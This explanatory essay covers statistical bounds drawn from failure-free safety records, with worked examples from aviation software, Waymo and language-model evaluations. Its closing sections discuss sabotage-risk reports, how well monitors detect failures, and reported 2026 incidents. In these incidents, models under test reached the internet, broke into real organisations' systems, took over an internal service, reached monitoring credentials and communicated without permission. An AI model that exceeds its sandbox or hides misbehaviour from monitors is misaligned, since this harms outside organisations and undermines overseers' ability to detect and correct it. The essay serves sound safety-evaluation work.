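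Repeated answers to one question can be even less informative. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the prompt. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

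Clustering doesn't always matter, though. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for shared prompts made almost no difference in votes where people compared two models' answers. So evaluators have to measure r for each kind of test. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found that the estimate of r settled after 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks, but needed at least 32 for complex reasoning.

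When a record contains no failures, r is undefined because there is no variation to divide between clusters. An evaluator then has to take r from a similar test that did produce failures, perhaps of an older model, or calculate the bound for several plausible values of r.

### The beta-binomial model

The upper bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures at all, but the design effect corrects only the variance, a measure of how widely results would spread if someone repeated the test. Putting the effective sample size straight into the formula for the bound can therefore give the wrong answer.

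The beta-binomial model gives that probability directly. Each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Some templates might be nearly harmless while a few cause frequent failures. If p is the average failure rate and s = 1/r − 1, the chance that all m trials in a cluster pass is the product of the terms 1 − ps/(s + i), with i running from 0 to m − 1. Raising this product to the power of the number of clusters gives the chance of a clean record. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the upper bound, as before.

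For 500 clean prompts from 20 templates, with 25 prompts each, the results are:

| Assumption | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| All 500 prompts are independent | 0.6% |
| r = 0.1, beta-binomial model | 1.2% |
| r = 0.1, effective sample size of 147 put into the formula | 2.0% |
| r = 1, so that each template is one trial | 13.9% |

Here the shortcut exaggerates the correction, and ignoring the clusters makes the bound half as large as it should be. The beta-binomial model can also handle clusters of different sizes and records with a few failures. Its weakness is that it assumes a beta distribution, and a record without failures gives no way to check the shape of that distribution. The last row shows that the value of r matters more than the choice of method.

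### A million copies of one model

Every copy of a language model has the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, so every copy shares any flaw in those weights. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single flaw or event that makes many units fail together.

Suppose a model holds a million conversations a day for 50 days and nobody observes a serious failure. If the conversations are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6 per 100 million conversations. But some failures might need a shared trigger, such as a faulty update to the model's instructions or a new attack that spreads online within hours, and thousands of copies could then fail on the same day. For this kind of failure, the number of trials is closer to 50 days than 50 million conversations, and the upper bound on the chance of such a failure on any given day is 5.8 percent.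 Even that bound assumes that a trigger is equally likely each day and that the days are independent.

The 50 million conversations remain good evidence about how often this model fails in ordinary use. But they all come from one model, so they count as only one trial of whether the developer's training methods tend to produce dangerous models.

Testing several models provides less evidence than the same number of independent trials would, because developers train them on overlapping data and improve them against the same benchmarks. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models vote on which software packages were relevant to cryptography. The number of positive votes per package varied about three times as much as it would have if the models had voted independently, so the five votes were worth about 1.6 independent ones. This probably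 overstates the dependence, since models also agree when they are all correct, but five models that pass the same safety test are still unlikely to be five independent confirmations.

Rewording prompts doesn't guarantee variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 prompts and four paraphrases of each, and found that responses stayed relatively consistent across the paraphrases. But similar wording in ordinary answers doesn't prove that safety failures coincide, and attackers have sometimes got past a model's refusal by putting a request in the past tense. A reworded prompt therefore adds some evidence, but an evaluator can't assume that it counts as a full independent trial.

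### Stopping, selecting and testing many hazards

Even independent trials can mislead if their results influence which of them end up in the record. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of failing each trial, and it may pass only if the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is below 1 percent. An evaluator who plans 299 trials and allows no failures will wrongly pass it about 5 percent of the time.

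Another evaluator also begins with 299 trials but keeps going if the result is disappointing. She checks again at 473, 628 and 773 trials, where tests with lengths fixed in advance would allow one, two and three failures respectively, and stops as soon as the bound is low enough. Because she gives the system four chances, she passes it about 11 percent of the time. An evaluator who discards each failed test and starts over does worse, passing the system 22 percent of the time within five attempts.

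Bayesian estimates are less sensitive to how the evaluator decides when to stop testing. Someone who starts from the same prior and sees all 773 trials reaches the same posterior whatever stopping point the evaluator had planned. But the estimate will still be misleading if the evaluator discards the failed tests.

Companies can also choose which period to report. A system that fails once a month on average, at random times, has a 5 percent chance of getting through any given quarter without a failure. Over three years, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of the twelve quarters has no failures. The chance is higher if the company can start the three-month period on any date. A record that begins just after the latest failure contains no failures, however dangerous the system is.

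Testing for many hazards creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests for twenty hazards, with 299 separate trials for each, and every hazard occurs at a rate of 1 percent. Each test has only a 5 percent chance of finding no occurrences, but the chance that at least one test finds none is 64 percent if the tests are independent. To bring the overall chance back to 5 percent, the developer can divide the 5 percent allowed for each test by twenty and test each hazard at 99.75 percent confidence. That takes 597 trials per hazard with no occurrences, about twice as many.

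If the developer can check every trial for all twenty hazards, it can instead define a failure as any of them appearing. A single run of 299 clean trials then puts the 95 percent upper bound on their combined rate at 1 percent. The developer has to choose this definition before the test, because dropping a hazard from the list after it appears would bring back the selection problem.

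## Working out how long a record a safety target needs

So far the calculations have started from a finished record and ended with an upper bound on the failure rate. Someone planning a test works in the other direction. She chooses the highest failure rate she could tolerate and the confidence she wants, then calculates how many independent trials the system has to pass without a failure:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

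At 95 percent confidence, this is close to 3/p.

| Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence if one fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 461,000 | 474,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
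| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

One failure lengthens the test by 58 percent, and a second lengthens it to 6.3/p, a little over twice the original length. These figures assume that the evaluator decided beforehand how many failures to allow and that nobody changed the system after a failure. If the developer repairs the fault, the earlier trials tested a different system from the current one.

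A test that allows no failures is the shortest possible, but it rejects many acceptable systems. A system that fails at half the tolerable rate has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and one that fails at a tenth of the tolerable rate has a 74 percent chance. Suppose an evaluator wants a system with half the tolerable rate to pass at least 80 percent of the time, and a system at the limit to pass only 5 percent of the time. She then needs about 19.4/p trials, where p is the tolerable failure rate, with up to twelve failures allowed. This test is 6.5 times as long as the one that allows no failures.

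### Targets of one in a billion

In civil aviation, the usual requirement for critical equipment is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that this is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But by the formula above, a single computer would have to run for 342,000 years without a failure to show that it met the requirement.

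Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. With ten copies running, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. They noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Even these times are too short for a firm conclusion, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

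They also checked whether engineers could extrapolate a program's reliability from its improvement as they removed bugs. One experimental program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the engineers would have needed to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Testing finds frequent faults before rare ones, so each successive fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to failure grew less than fourfold.

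Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day in normal use but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, the same target takes about 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million. Flight computers are too fast for this to help, but it matters for any software that testers can run quickly on large numbers of inputs. By 2011, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now whether the simulation was trustworthy and whether the "test oracle", the procedure that judges each output right or wrong, made mistakes.

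### What a failure-free period predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how much a clean period says about the future. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate and that, before the test, an observer treats all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When the second run is as long as the pilot (t = t₀), this probability is one half, which is the continuous-time version of Laplace's formula for that case. An observer who starts with no other knowledge and wants even odds of a billion clean hours therefore has to see a billion clean hours first.

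A stronger prior shortens the test, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, an engineer wants a 50 percent chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. With the uniform prior, a test without failures would leave her with about a 0.1 percent chance of a million more hours without one. With one of the priors they tried, she would have to start at 46 percent to reach 50, so the test would add only four percentage points. With another, she would have to start at 49.9 percent.

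Engineers have drawn opposite lessons from this. Some cite it to defend the rules for certifying aircraft software, which require good development practice rather than a demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable system and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. They prefer to design the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance, for example, did not let designers assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testing software to that level takes 29,956 demands without a failure, which is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini never proposed one limit for all software, because what an engineer can show depends on the system and the available evidence. In 2011 they complained that other writers had attributed such limits to them.

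### The 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by this rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take 12.5 years. Reported injuries were more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

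A fleet as deadly as human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only 5 percent of the time, so only a much safer fleet is likely to pass. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence, researchers need about 96 deaths, because the relative error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100 cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that cars might need hundreds of years of test driving.

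The 400-year estimate depends heavily on the size of the fleet. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the claim that the task is impossible. But most of the evidence would then come from cars driving among the public before anyone had established their death rate.

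Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that software updates and new conditions may invalidate earlier miles, and that the death rate from human driving is hard to determine. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agreed that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a best case. A record that is too short even if every mile counts would also be too short if some miles had to be excluded.

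### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them since March. The total is almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their figure assumes no deaths, and Koopman had already counted two fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars by the time the fleet had driven about 100 million miles.

For less severe outcomes, the record is long enough to support strong claims. Waymo publishes the difference between its crash count and the count expected of human drivers on the same mix of streets, both as a number and as a percentage. The counts below are calculated from those figures, and the intervals assume the human rate is known exactly.

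| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

Although Waymo had only three crashes, the last interval is well away from zero because human drivers would have had far more. Waymo could have shown a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers with as few as 14 million miles without a serious crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) already found a statistically significant reduction at 56.7 million miles. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo's own crashes, so the objection critics sometimes raise, that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the trillions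 of miles Americans drive each year, matters very little.

The intervals don't account for some sources of error. Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious crashes, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent, so a few missing reports would not change the conclusion. The comparison for all injuries depends more on judgement, because Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

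The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over that distance, with about a 15 percent chance of having none. The Atlanta figure is therefore much less convincing than the 94 percent reduction in San Francisco, where Waymo had two serious crashes and human drivers would have had about 33.

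The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles that were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Axios reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, probably because it had driven few miles there. The IIHS compared Waymo with an average of human drivers that includes drunk, tired and distracted people, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

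### Why claims about deaths are still premature

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes in its comparison could have been fatal. The upper bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if there were two, and 2.9 if there were three. A rate of fatal crashes is not quite the same as a rate of deaths, but both bounds are more than twice the human figure of 1.09 deaths. The lower bound for two crashes is 0.13, about an eighth of the human figure. On this record, the fleet could be far safer than human drivers or considerably deadlier.

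With no more than two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to bring the upper bound down to 1.09. At its spring 2026 pace, that would take about another year and a half, and each further fatal crash would add to the time needed. Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* put the shortfall at about a billion miles.

Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* accuses the industry of "declaring victory on safety" before it has statistical confidence about deaths. Some of Waymo's defenders think the evidence is already strong enough. Jonathan Slotkin, writing in the *New York Times* when the fleet had driven about 100 million miles, compared the results to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment clearly works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) replied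 that the trends would not be trustworthy until the cars had driven billions of miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* bases that claim on a rate of serious injuries about one-tenth that of human drivers.

Much of this dispute is about which outcome to measure. A trial could reasonably have stopped by now if it measured serious injuries, but not if it measured deaths. Waymo's defenders can answer that a car with few serious crashes probably has few fatal ones too. That is plausible, but it assumes that about the same share of serious crashes are fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. If both fatal crashes that Koopman counted are among Waymo's three serious ones, Waymo's share is two in three, far higher than for human drivers. Three crashes are too few to draw a conclusion from, and Waymo may not have caused any of them, but they don't support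 the assumption.

Waymo also offers evidence that doesn't depend on mileage. Its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are among the leading causes of fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in place of each driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good reason to expect fewer deaths of the kinds human drivers cause, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of fatal crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

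Even a low death rate would not satisfy Koopman if the remaining deaths fell mainly on one group, such as children at crossings. Waymo's injury record shows no sign of such a shift. Its cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists.

### Clean prompts for language models

Running a prompt takes far less time than a road trip, so evaluators of language models can easily run enough prompts for the first few rows of the table. Kaur calculated how many clean prompts an evaluator needs to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 under several standards of evidence. The same formulas give the other rows. The last two columns compare a model at the stated harm rate with one at half that rate.

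| Harm rate to exclude | Prompts to keep false certification below 5% | Prompts to halve the odds of danger | Prompts to cut the odds of danger tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 |

If a model answers 299 test prompts without a harmful answer, its developer can claim that fewer than 1 in 100 similar prompts produce one. With 2,995 such prompts, the developer can claim fewer than 1 in 1,000, and with 29,956, fewer than 1 in 10,000. Each claim requires independent prompts that resemble those the model will receive in use. Even a rate below 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough for a popular model, because a service that receives a million such prompts a week could still give nearly 100 harmful answers in that week.

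Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a feasible maximum. At that size, a clean result halves the odds of danger only if the harm rate being tested for is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

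An evaluator can also count a more common event. Flagging borderline answers as well as clearly harmful ones raises the measured rate, so testing a limit on that rate takes fewer prompts. As with counting serious injuries instead of deaths, the result is reassuring only if a low rate of borderline answers predicts a low rate of harmful ones.

### Deciding that a capability is absent

Developers often test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find a way into a secure computer network. A single success shows that it can, but no number of failures proves that its chance of success is zero. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore treats absence as a claim that the model's success rate is below a stated threshold. If the threshold is 1 percent, for example,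 a model exactly at the threshold would fail all of 100 independent trials 37 percent of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

They also propose a sequential test, a method from the 1940s that lets evaluators check the results after every trial and stop when the evidence is strong enough. On average, it needs up to 40 percent fewer trials when the capability is absent. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator wants to distinguish a dangerous model, which succeeds in 1 percent of trials, from an acceptable one, which succeeds in 0.1 percent, with at most about a 5 percent chance of error either way.

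She starts with a likelihood ratio of 1. Each time the model fails at the task, she multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, which lowers it slightly. Each time it succeeds, she multiplies by 10. She declares the capability absent if the ratio falls to 1/19 and present if it reaches 19. Without any successes, she can stop after 326 trials. One early success adds about 254 trials. If two come close together at the start, she stops and declares the capability present.

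For an acceptable model, this takes about 415 trials on average. A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs 628 trials and allows two successes, so this method takes about 34 percent fewer trials on average. The evaluator in the previous section who kept extending her test passed dangerous systems too often because she applied a standard designed for a single check. With this method, she can check after every trial because the stopping limits, set in advance, account for repeated checks.

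### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have run simulations or verified a simple backup system that stops a car when the main software fails. Bayesian methods can use this knowledge, but few people can justify a complete prior, and the prior's details strongly affect the answer when the record is short and free of failures.

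Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini and other researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid inventing those details. It was first used mainly for nuclear protection software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to records that contain failures. The assessor states only two beliefs about the failure rate:

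- With probability θ, the system already meets an engineering goal, ε, which is stricter than the tolerable rate, p.
- The rate is certainly above some tiny floor, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. Each of these priors puts probability θ on rates that meet the goal. A clean record is more likely at lower rates, so the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at the goal, the highest rate allowed. It puts the remaining probability just above the tolerable rate, where the claim is false but a clean record is still fairly likely.

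With only two possible rates left, Bayes' rule gives the number of clean trials needed for 95 percent confidence:

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the tolerable rate and one hundredth of that as the goal. They calculated the distances for 10 and 90 percent prior confidence, and the other two distances come from the formula.

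| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Someone who starts with even odds needs almost the same distance as Kalra and Paddock calculated. For a language model with a tolerable failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million, the same method requires about 7,500 clean prompts at 90 percent prior confidence and 52,000 at 10 percent. The usual formula requires 29,956.

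An obvious objection is that most of the final confidence comes from the prior. At 90 percent prior confidence, the 69 million miles raise confidence only to 95 percent, and at 95 percent the cars need no road testing at all. The assessor must already be nearly sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, which is a much stronger claim than the one the test is meant to establish. Strigini accepts that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on confidence before it. The method's advantage is that it states the prior belief as a single number, so critics can ask what supports it. For a car, a verified backup system may provide part of that support. Engineers can verify few components of a language model as thoroughly, so a developer would find it much harder to justify 90 percent.

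A failure also sharply increases the distance the method requires. After one death, the worst-case prior moves the favourable probability from the goal down to the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the record counts heavily against the claim. With the floor Zhao and colleagues used, one death per million billion miles, the distance needed at 90 percent prior confidence rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. Under the standard calculation, one death raises it from 275 million to 435 million. Most of the larger increase comes from the choice of floor, which has no effect when there are no deaths.

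## Checking whether failures would have been noticed

Every bound so far assumes that if a failure had happened, someone would have noticed and recorded it. The chance of this is the detection probability, d. When a system fails with probability p and people notice each failure with probability d, a trial adds a failure to the record with probability pd. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − pd)^n instead of (1 − p)^n, and the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about:

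3 / (nd)

For a clean record of 1,000 independent trials, the results are:

| Detection probability | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 trials at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 30 |

Noticing only one failure in ten weakens the evidence as much as discarding nine-tenths of the trials. A record of 1,000 clean trials cannot rule out any failure rate if d, the chance of noticing a failure, is below about 0.003, because even a system that failed every time would have more than a 5 percent chance of leaving a clean record.

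For a failure to be detected, a log has to capture it, a person or monitoring program has to look at the log and recognise what happened, and the news has to reach whoever writes the assurance. Suppose capturing, looking, recognising and reporting succeed 90, 50, 80 and 80 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a detection probability of 0.29, and the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean trials is then about 1 percent. If reviewers read a random 5 percent of the logs and have no other way to learn of failures, the detection probability can't exceed 0.05.

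Using a single value of d ignores differences between failures. A chatbot's user will usually notice an insult but may never notice a wrong dosage. Sabotage by an AI model may be especially hard to notice, because a model competent enough to do serious damage may also be competent enough to hide it.

### Estimating detection with planted failures

The detection probability is usually unknown, because calculating it directly requires counting all failures, including the ones nobody noticed. Developers can estimate it by planting failures without warning the reviewers. They insert known examples of misbehaviour into the logs, or make a system misbehave on purpose, and count how many the reviewers catch.

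If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted failures, the best estimate of the detection rate d is 0.5, but the 95 percent lower bound is only 0.30. Using 0.30 raises the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean trials from 0.6 percent to 1 percent. That is still slightly too low, because it combines two bounds that each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10 percent. Allowing 2.5 percent for each brings the upper bound to about 1.4 percent. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted failures, the 95 percent lower bound on d is about 0.90.

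To test whether real failures would have been noticed, planted failures have to resemble them, and the test has to cover every step of detection. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it three days later to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of the company's monitoring system. A high detection rate for one component is only an upper limit on the rate for the whole chain. On 22 October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its own AI agents, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

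### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

From the start, Anthropic's ratings of sabotage risk depended on detection. In a pilot report finished in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) called Claude Opus 4's contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". It gave four grounds: Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it showed no consistent dangerous goals, it resembled earlier models that Anthropic knew better, and monitoring and security measures limited what it could do. Anthropic admitted that these measures were incomplete and that the risk could rise substantially if any one of the four grounds weakened substantially.

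Part of Anthropic's case was that if Opus 4 attempted anything as difficult as sabotage, it would fail visibly often enough for staff to notice a general tendency. This argument is sensible for a clumsy model but weakens as models improve, and Anthropic expected that near-future models might be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards. Anthropic left out most evidence from Opus 4's public use so that the analysis could also apply to later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) noted this wider claim, which Anthropic limited to models with similar abilities and risks. The claim covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

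Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating for sabotage. To argue that the model had no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently, Anthropic made three claims and considered none of them sufficient alone:

- A model trained by its current methods was unlikely to have such goals.
- Tests, and monitoring of early use, had found no evidence of them.
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

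It added that the model's limited abilities would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under the existing safeguards.

The claim about training methods rested heavily on the clean record of earlier models. Anthropic argued that people had used these models so widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, that if any had pursued such goals, the company would "likely expect to have seen warning signs". Anthropic took their absence to suggest that its methods tend to produce models without such goals. It considered Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the conclusion to carry over.

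Anthropic itself stated the main weakness of this argument. A model might decide that it couldn't risk getting caught and act only in ways that would "remain unnoticed over many months", in which case good behaviour in public use would be insufficient evidence. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a current model would act this way without smaller failures revealing it first, but this reply depends on someone noticing those failures.

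When METR reviewed a separate Anthropic report on Opus 4.6, it agreed with the rating partly because the model had been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents". METR did not quantify this evidence, but an invented example shows how much its strength depends on whether people would notice an incident. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 90 percent chance of causing a major incident within those weeks. If people were certain to notice the incident, weeks without a reported one would lower the probability of danger from 10 to 1.1 percent. With a 50 percent chance of noticing, the probability would fall only to 5.8 percent, and with a 10 percent chance, to 9.2 percent.

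METR had found examples of low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's pre-release assessment missed, and suspected that "there might be other similar behaviors that have not yet been detected". As deliberately planted failures might have done, these examples showed that detection was imperfect. They weren't enough to estimate how much misbehaviour the assessment had missed.

### The break-ins of 2026

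Developers test whether their models can break into computer networks by having them attack invented targets, usually with the normal safeguards switched off. These tests are supposed to be cut off from the internet, but in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during such tests and broke into the systems of real organisations.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed, and when |
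| --- | --- | --- |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August |
| Three other Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| OpenAI models gained forbidden access to the internet | Late May | A team at OpenAI, at about the same time |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |

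OpenAI's models were searching Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, for the answers to their exercises. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led its security team to investigate, and a day later the team found evidence linking OpenAI's models to the intrusion. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it disclosed its part on 21 July.

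OpenAI had several earlier chances to find the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw models communicating without permission and using the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of exercise, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that models had taken control of an internal service. The responders repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage didn't know how much the models had been communicating with each other. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of these early signals.

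The logs and alerts therefore worked at least partly. Detection failed mainly at the later steps, when people had to recognise how serious the behaviour was and tell the right colleagues. An estimate of d based only on whether the monitoring tool raised an alert would have been too high. Axios reported that the models also reached 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI's safeguards can't be treated as independent of the failures they are meant to detect if a failing system can reach them.

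### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

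In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access. These included the January incident, in which the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed the incident in September and said that, on a preliminary assessment, it was no more severe than the other three.

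The January incident came before the February rating and METR's remark in March, and it involved a version of the model that both were assessing. Neither organisation knew about it. The other break-ins in the table happened later. METR's remark was still accurate, because it concerned public use and the January break-in happened during a private test. Incidents in public use may also be more likely to be noticed, because customers, journalists and outside researchers are watching. But if organisations don't notice a model in their own systems, weeks without a reported incident are weaker evidence than they seem.

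The 141,006 runs show how wrong an upper bound can be when nobody has checked closely for failures. Before the review, someone who assumed that every run was clean, independent and fully monitored would have calculated a 95 percent upper bound of one break-in per 47,000 runs. The review found break-ins in six runs, or about one in 23,500, which is twice that bound. Four of the six repeated the same exercise against the same company, so they were far from independent. If those four are counted as one incident, there were three incidents in total, and the observed rate equals the bound.

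Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used automated review on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample's size. A random 5 percent sample would have had a 74 percent chance of including none of the six runs, in which case even a perfect reviewer would have missed them. In a separate programme that checked training exercises for flaws, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

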